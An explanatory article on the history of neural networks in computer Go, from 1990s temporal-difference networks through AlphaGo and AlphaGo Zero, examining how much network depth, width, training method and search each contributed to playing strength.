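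Chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and then score the position. This works because the remaining pieces are a fair guide to who is winning. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) explains that the number of stones is a poor guide in Go. Nobody had found good rules for judging a position either, so the best programs before 2014 used Monte Carlo tree search. They played many quick games to the end from the current position, with random or nearly random moves, and preferred the moves that led to the most wins. These programs played at the level of strong amateurs.

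Neural networks can shrink the search in two ways. A policy network assigns a probability to each move in a position, so the program can ignore unpromising ones. Considering five moves at each turn instead of 250 reduces the number of ten-move sequences from about 10²⁴ to fewer than ten million. A value network estimates who will win from a position, so the program can stop looking ahead before the game ends.

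### Networks with a few hundred weights

In the early 1990s, Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski trained networks to score positions on a small 9-by-9 board (*Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*). Their method, temporal difference learning, moves the network's score for each position closer to its score for the next one, and the score for the last position closer to the actual result.

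Their first network had one fully connected hidden layer of 40 neurons and needed 659,000 games against itself to narrowly beat Wally, a weak free program. They then used convolution, since a pattern of stones works much the same anywhere on the board, and trained the network to predict who would own each point instead of only the final margin. The new network had fewer than 500 weights and narrowly beat Wally after 3,000 games against itself. After training against other programs, it beat The Many Faces of Go, a commercial program, set to a low level. The group added hidden layers one at a time during training but did not report what each contributed, so the 200-fold reduction in games is mainly evidence for convolution and a richer training signal.

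*The Integration of A Priori Knowledge into a Go Playing Neural Network* (Enzenberger, 1996) describes a program with more built-in knowledge of the game. The program treated connected stones as one unit, and its inputs included how close each unit was to capture. The network had one hidden layer, with 3, 12 or 24 neurons per unit. After about 4,500 games against itself, the widest version played evenly with Many Faces set to level 8 of 20, and it played more steadily than the narrower versions.

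### Predicting expert moves

Records of human games later supplied millions of training examples. A policy network can learn from them much as an image network learns from labelled photographs, with the position as the picture and the expert's move as one of 361 labels. In 2008, Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair trained a two-layer convolutional network this way. Clark and Storkey used up to eight layers, and Maddison, Huang and colleagues used 12 hidden layers and an output layer in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014).

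The table gives the share of test positions in which the network's first choice was the expert's move. The layer counts include the output layer.

| Network | Layers | Input includes recent moves | Professional games | Online games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and Nair, 2008 | 2 | No | 21.8% | |
| Sutskever and Nair, 2008 | 2 | Yes | 34.6% | |
| Clark and Storkey, 2014, smaller | 5 | No | 36.8% | |
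| Clark and Storkey, 2014, larger | 8 | No | 41.1% | 44.4% |
| Maddison and colleagues, 2014 | 13 | Yes | | 55.2% |
| AlphaGo, version used in matches, 2016 | 13 | Yes | | 55.4% |
| AlphaGo, most accurate version, 2016 | 13 | Yes | | 57.0% |

Accuracy rises with the number of layers, but other things changed too, including the input. Players often respond near the last stone, so knowing the recent moves makes the next one much easier to predict. With a 13-layer network, Silver and colleagues measured an accuracy of 47.6% when the input showed only the stones and 54.7% when it also showed how long ago each stone was played. That 7.1-point gain is about two thirds of the accuracy gap between the 8-layer and 13-layer networks on online games.

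Clark and Storkey deliberately left recent moves out of their network's input because they suspected that it would learn to copy the experts' habits instead of judging the position. AlphaGo's tests partly support this suspicion, since adding recent moves raised the network's win rate against AlphaGo's standard policy network only from 25% to 30%.

Among networks not given recent moves, the gain from two layers to five looks larger. Clark and Storkey used several special techniques, such as forcing each filter to be symmetrical because a reflected board is the same game. Even without any of these, their five-layer network reached 33.5%, nearly 12 points above the two-layer one, but it also had two to three times as many filters per layer.

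The cleanest test of depth in Go comes from Maddison and colleagues, who trained networks of different depths on the same 27.4 million positions. They had each network play GnuGo, an older program, with the network always choosing its most likely move without search. The weight counts below are calculated from the published filter sizes.

| Hidden layers | Filters per layer | Weights | Accuracy | Wins against GnuGo |
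|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37,000 | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 128 | 550,000 | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 | 128 | 1.1 million | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 1.9 million | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 | 128 | 2.3 million | 55.2% | 97.2% |

Maddison and colleagues contrast the first and last rows, 3.4% and 97.2%, as evidence that larger and deeper networks are far better. But more than half of that difference comes from width. Players' strength is usually measured on the Elo scale, on which the gap between two players is

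400 × log₁₀(wins ÷ losses),

so a player who wins 79% of games is 230 points ahead. By this formula, widening the three-layer network was worth about 660 points, and going from 3 hidden layers to 12 was worth about 530. The widening multiplied the weights by 15 and the deepening multiplied them by 4, so layers were the cheaper way to gain strength.

There was no wide three-layer network with 2.3 million weights for comparison, so some of the 530 points may come from the extra weights. Some may also come because the deeper network covers more of the board. With these filter sizes, each output depends on a window about 9 intersections wide in the network with three hidden layers and about 27 wide in the one with 12. Distant groups of stones can affect each other in Go, and widening a layer doesn't enlarge the window. Larger filters would, but Clark and Storkey found that deep networks with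 many small filters gave better accuracy for the same running time.

Some gains in strength needed no change to the network's shape. Maddison and colleagues included the player's rank in the input so that the trained network could imitate players of different strengths. Against a fixed opponent, it won 49% of games when imitating a 1 dan (a fairly strong amateur) and 68% when imitating a 9 dan, a difference of about 135 Elo points.

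### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo's policy network had the same depth as the 2014 network, and the version used in matches was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate. Between 2014 and 2016, DeepMind mainly changed how it trained and used its networks.

After learning from human games, the policy network played against earlier versions of itself for a day on 50 GPUs. Training made the moves in games it won more likely and the moves in games it lost less likely. The trained network won more than 80% of its games against the network it had started from. Without any search, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, a program that simulates 100,000 games per move, while the 2014 network had won 11%. Self-play did not change the network's structure, so these gains came from training.

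The value network also needed a different kind of data. When trained on whole human games, it memorised who had won each one, because neighbouring positions differ by a single stone and share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The group then generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play. With the same kind of network, the errors became 0.226 and 0.234, so almost all the overfitting had gone.

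AlphaGo used both networks inside a tree search. Before each move, it ran many simulations, each following the tree of positions examined so far. At every step, the program took the move with the highest value of

average result so far + P / (1 + N),

up to a scaling factor on the second term, where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. Suppose one move has an average result of 0.50, a probability of 0.4 and 9 visits, which gives 0.54. Another has an average of 0.48, a probability of 0.3 and 2 visits, which gives 0.58, so the program tries the second one next.

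When a simulation reached a new position, the program evaluated it with the value network and with a fast playout to the end of the game. The playout chose each move with a simple linear rule that took 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. The program averaged the two results and used the average to update every move on the path. When time ran out, it played the move with the most visits.

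### AlphaGo with parts removed

Silver and colleagues removed different parts of AlphaGo and played the resulting versions against one another and against older programs. All had five seconds per move on the same kind of machine. Versions without the policy network used a rule based on small patterns of stones to choose which moves to search.

| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo rating |
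|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Yes, without search | No | No | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

AlphaGo's search rated 1,457 without any deep network, and its policy network rated 1,517 without search. The full program rated roughly 1,400 points above either, so the networks and the search each made the other far more useful, and giving each a fixed share of the result would be misleading. The search without networks was also weaker than the best older programs. The strongest of these, Crazy Stone, rated 1,929, which was 961 points below the full AlphaGo.

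These ablations compare deep networks with simple rules, and provide little evidence about how many layers the networks needed. Silver and colleagues could have tested depth by replacing the 13-layer policy network with one of three or six layers, but they varied only its width, its inputs and the number of board orientations over which it averaged its outputs.

The results for width show why a better network doesn't always make a better program. Without search, a network with 256 filters per layer won 67% of games against the standard one with 192. With search, it won only 55%, because it took 7.1 milliseconds per position instead of 4.8. The most accurate version, which averaged its predictions over eight orientations of the board, took 55 milliseconds and won just 5% with search. Extra layers also take time to compute, so a network can be too deep to work well with search.

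Computing power mattered a lot during play as well as in training. With the same networks, going from one GPU to eight raised AlphaGo's rating from 2,181 to 2,890. A version spread over 280 GPUs reached 3,168. The 709 points gained by adding seven GPUs exceed the 530 gained by quadrupling the depth of the 2014 network, though the two figures come from different programs and opponents.

### AlphaGo Zero

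A stronger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games, starting from random play and playing only against itself (DeepMind, 2017).

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that outputs both the move probabilities and an estimate of the winner. In training, a tree search guided by the network chooses each move. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so its results can serve as the training target. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the error for one position is

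(z − v)² − (π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + …),

where z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is the network's estimate of z, and π and p are the probabilities that the search and the network give to each move. If the player wins and the network had estimated 0.6, the first term is 0.16. If the search gives two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the network gives each 0.5, the second term is 0.69, and it falls to 0.50 once the network matches the search. A better network then makes the next search stronger.

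After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. It ran on one machine with four of Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

To separate the effect of the network's design from that of the training method, the group trained four versions of the network on the same self-play games and combined each with the same search. Two used AlphaGo Lee's plain convolutional design and two used AlphaGo Zero's residual design. In each pair, one version had separate networks for choosing moves and predicting the winner, and the other had a single network for both.

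- The residual design was worth over 600 Elo points.
- The joint network was worth around another 600.

A 600-point Elo lead means winning about 97% of games. The joint network added no layers. Silver and colleagues credit its gain partly to the saving in computation, but more to using one set of features both to predict moves and to evaluate positions, which reduces overfitting.

The 600-point gain from the residual design is the closest the AlphaGo tests come to measuring the effect of depth, but it also includes the effect of adding residual connections. AlphaGo Lee's networks had 12 convolutional layers, while AlphaGo Zero's had 20 residual blocks, or about 40 layers at the usual two per block, so the depth roughly tripled. In tests on photographs, residual connections had made no difference at 18 layers and a large one at 34, so in Go too, the extra layers and the connections may each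 have depended on the other.

A longer run with 40 blocks, 40 days of training and 29 million games gave the final program a rating of 5,185, 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee's 3,739. If the 600-point gain from the deeper residual design carried over, it would account for about two fifths of the improvement, and depth for some part of that. This estimate is rough, because the final network was twice as deep as the one in the comparison and had far more training.

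The training method also mattered when the network stayed the same. A network of AlphaGo Zero's design, trained on human games, predicted 60.4% of expert moves on the online games, against 57.0% for the best 13-layer AlphaGo network in 2016. The extra depth probably helped. But within 24 hours of training, the self-taught player was beating the one trained on human games, though it predicted fewer expert moves.

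Without search, the final AlphaGo Zero network had an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui using search and 176 GPUs. A deep network can evidently learn much of what earlier programs had to work out by searching during play. But this network learned from games in which search had chosen the moves, and using search during play still raised its rating by 2,130 points.

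### A thousand layers for learning by trial

AlphaGo Zero was unusually deep for a reinforcement learning system, meaning one that learns by trial and error. Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, note that most recent work in the field used networks of about two to five layers. They used networks of up to 1,024 layers in simulated tasks where an agent moves its body or handles objects.

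The agent received no demonstrations or rewards, so it had to explore from scratch and learn how to reach whatever goal it was given. Deeper networks improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50 and led to new kinds of behaviour as well as more frequent success. This is newer evidence that depth can matter a great deal when a system learns from its own attempts, though the tasks were very different from Go.

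However, the size of the gain depends partly on the starting point. An agent that goes from reaching its goal 1% of the time to 50% of the time has improved fiftyfold, mostly because the shallow network hardly worked. At a fixed width, adding layers also adds weights and computation, as it did for the Go networks of 2014.
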